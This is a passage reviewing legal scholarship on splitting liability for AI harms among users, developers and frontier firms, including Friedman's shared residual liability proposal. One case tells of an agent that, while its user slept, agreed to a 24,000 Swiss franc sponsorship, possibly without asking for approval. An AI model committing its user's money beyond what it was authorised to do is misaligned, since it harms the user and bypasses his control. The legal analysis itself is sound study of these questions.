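In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses interaction logs to divide responsibility between a user and a developer. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Yao would ask whether the agent had asked the user to approve the sponsorship or had chosen it alone. He relies on existing tort doctrines for dividing a loss, so the payments sum to the harm, but he gives no formula for the shares.

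Gabison and Xian (2025) write in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a company or person who delegates work may be liable for choosing an agent carelessly. If that agent then picks other agents, a claim for careless supervision is more likely to fit. Both claims seek compensation for the same loss, so the payments should sum to that loss however many grounds the victim has. Gabison and Xian also suggest that AI providers and users settle by contract who bears which losses. A contract that does only this leaves the total unchanged.

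Fines don't have to sum to the loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists regulatory fines and civil damages as separate ways to make companies bear the cost of AI harms. It also reports that law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence. Shares that sum to the harm can deter well under negligence, but only if courts can say what due care requires, and standards for AI safety are still emerging.

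*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company can't pay for all the harm it causes, other leading AI companies cover the shortfall. Each would pay in proportion to how risky it is, based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Suppose a disaster costs 100 billion dollars and the company that caused it can pay 40 billion. Three other companies with riskiness scores of 3, 2 and 1 would cover the remaining 60 billion by paying 30, 20 and 10 billion. The payments sum to the harm as long as the companies can afford them.

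These three companies may have contributed nothing to the disaster, so by the earlier definition they are overcharged. Friedman wants to compensate victims and give companies a reason to watch one another. He would normally make the responsible company pay all it can before the others pay anything, because if they started paying sooner, it could pass on costs that it could afford. He also considers exceptions for a company whose collapse would make matters worse, and suggests it could repay the others over time.

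Additive shares limit how much any one company will spend on watching the others. Suppose a safety tool costing 35 billion dollars would certainly prevent the disaster. None of the three would buy it alone, because each would save at most 30 billion. Together they would save 60 billion, so they would gain by sharing the cost. Friedman expects companies to make agreements to share such costs and proposes an explicit exemption from antitrust law in case the current rules prevent them.
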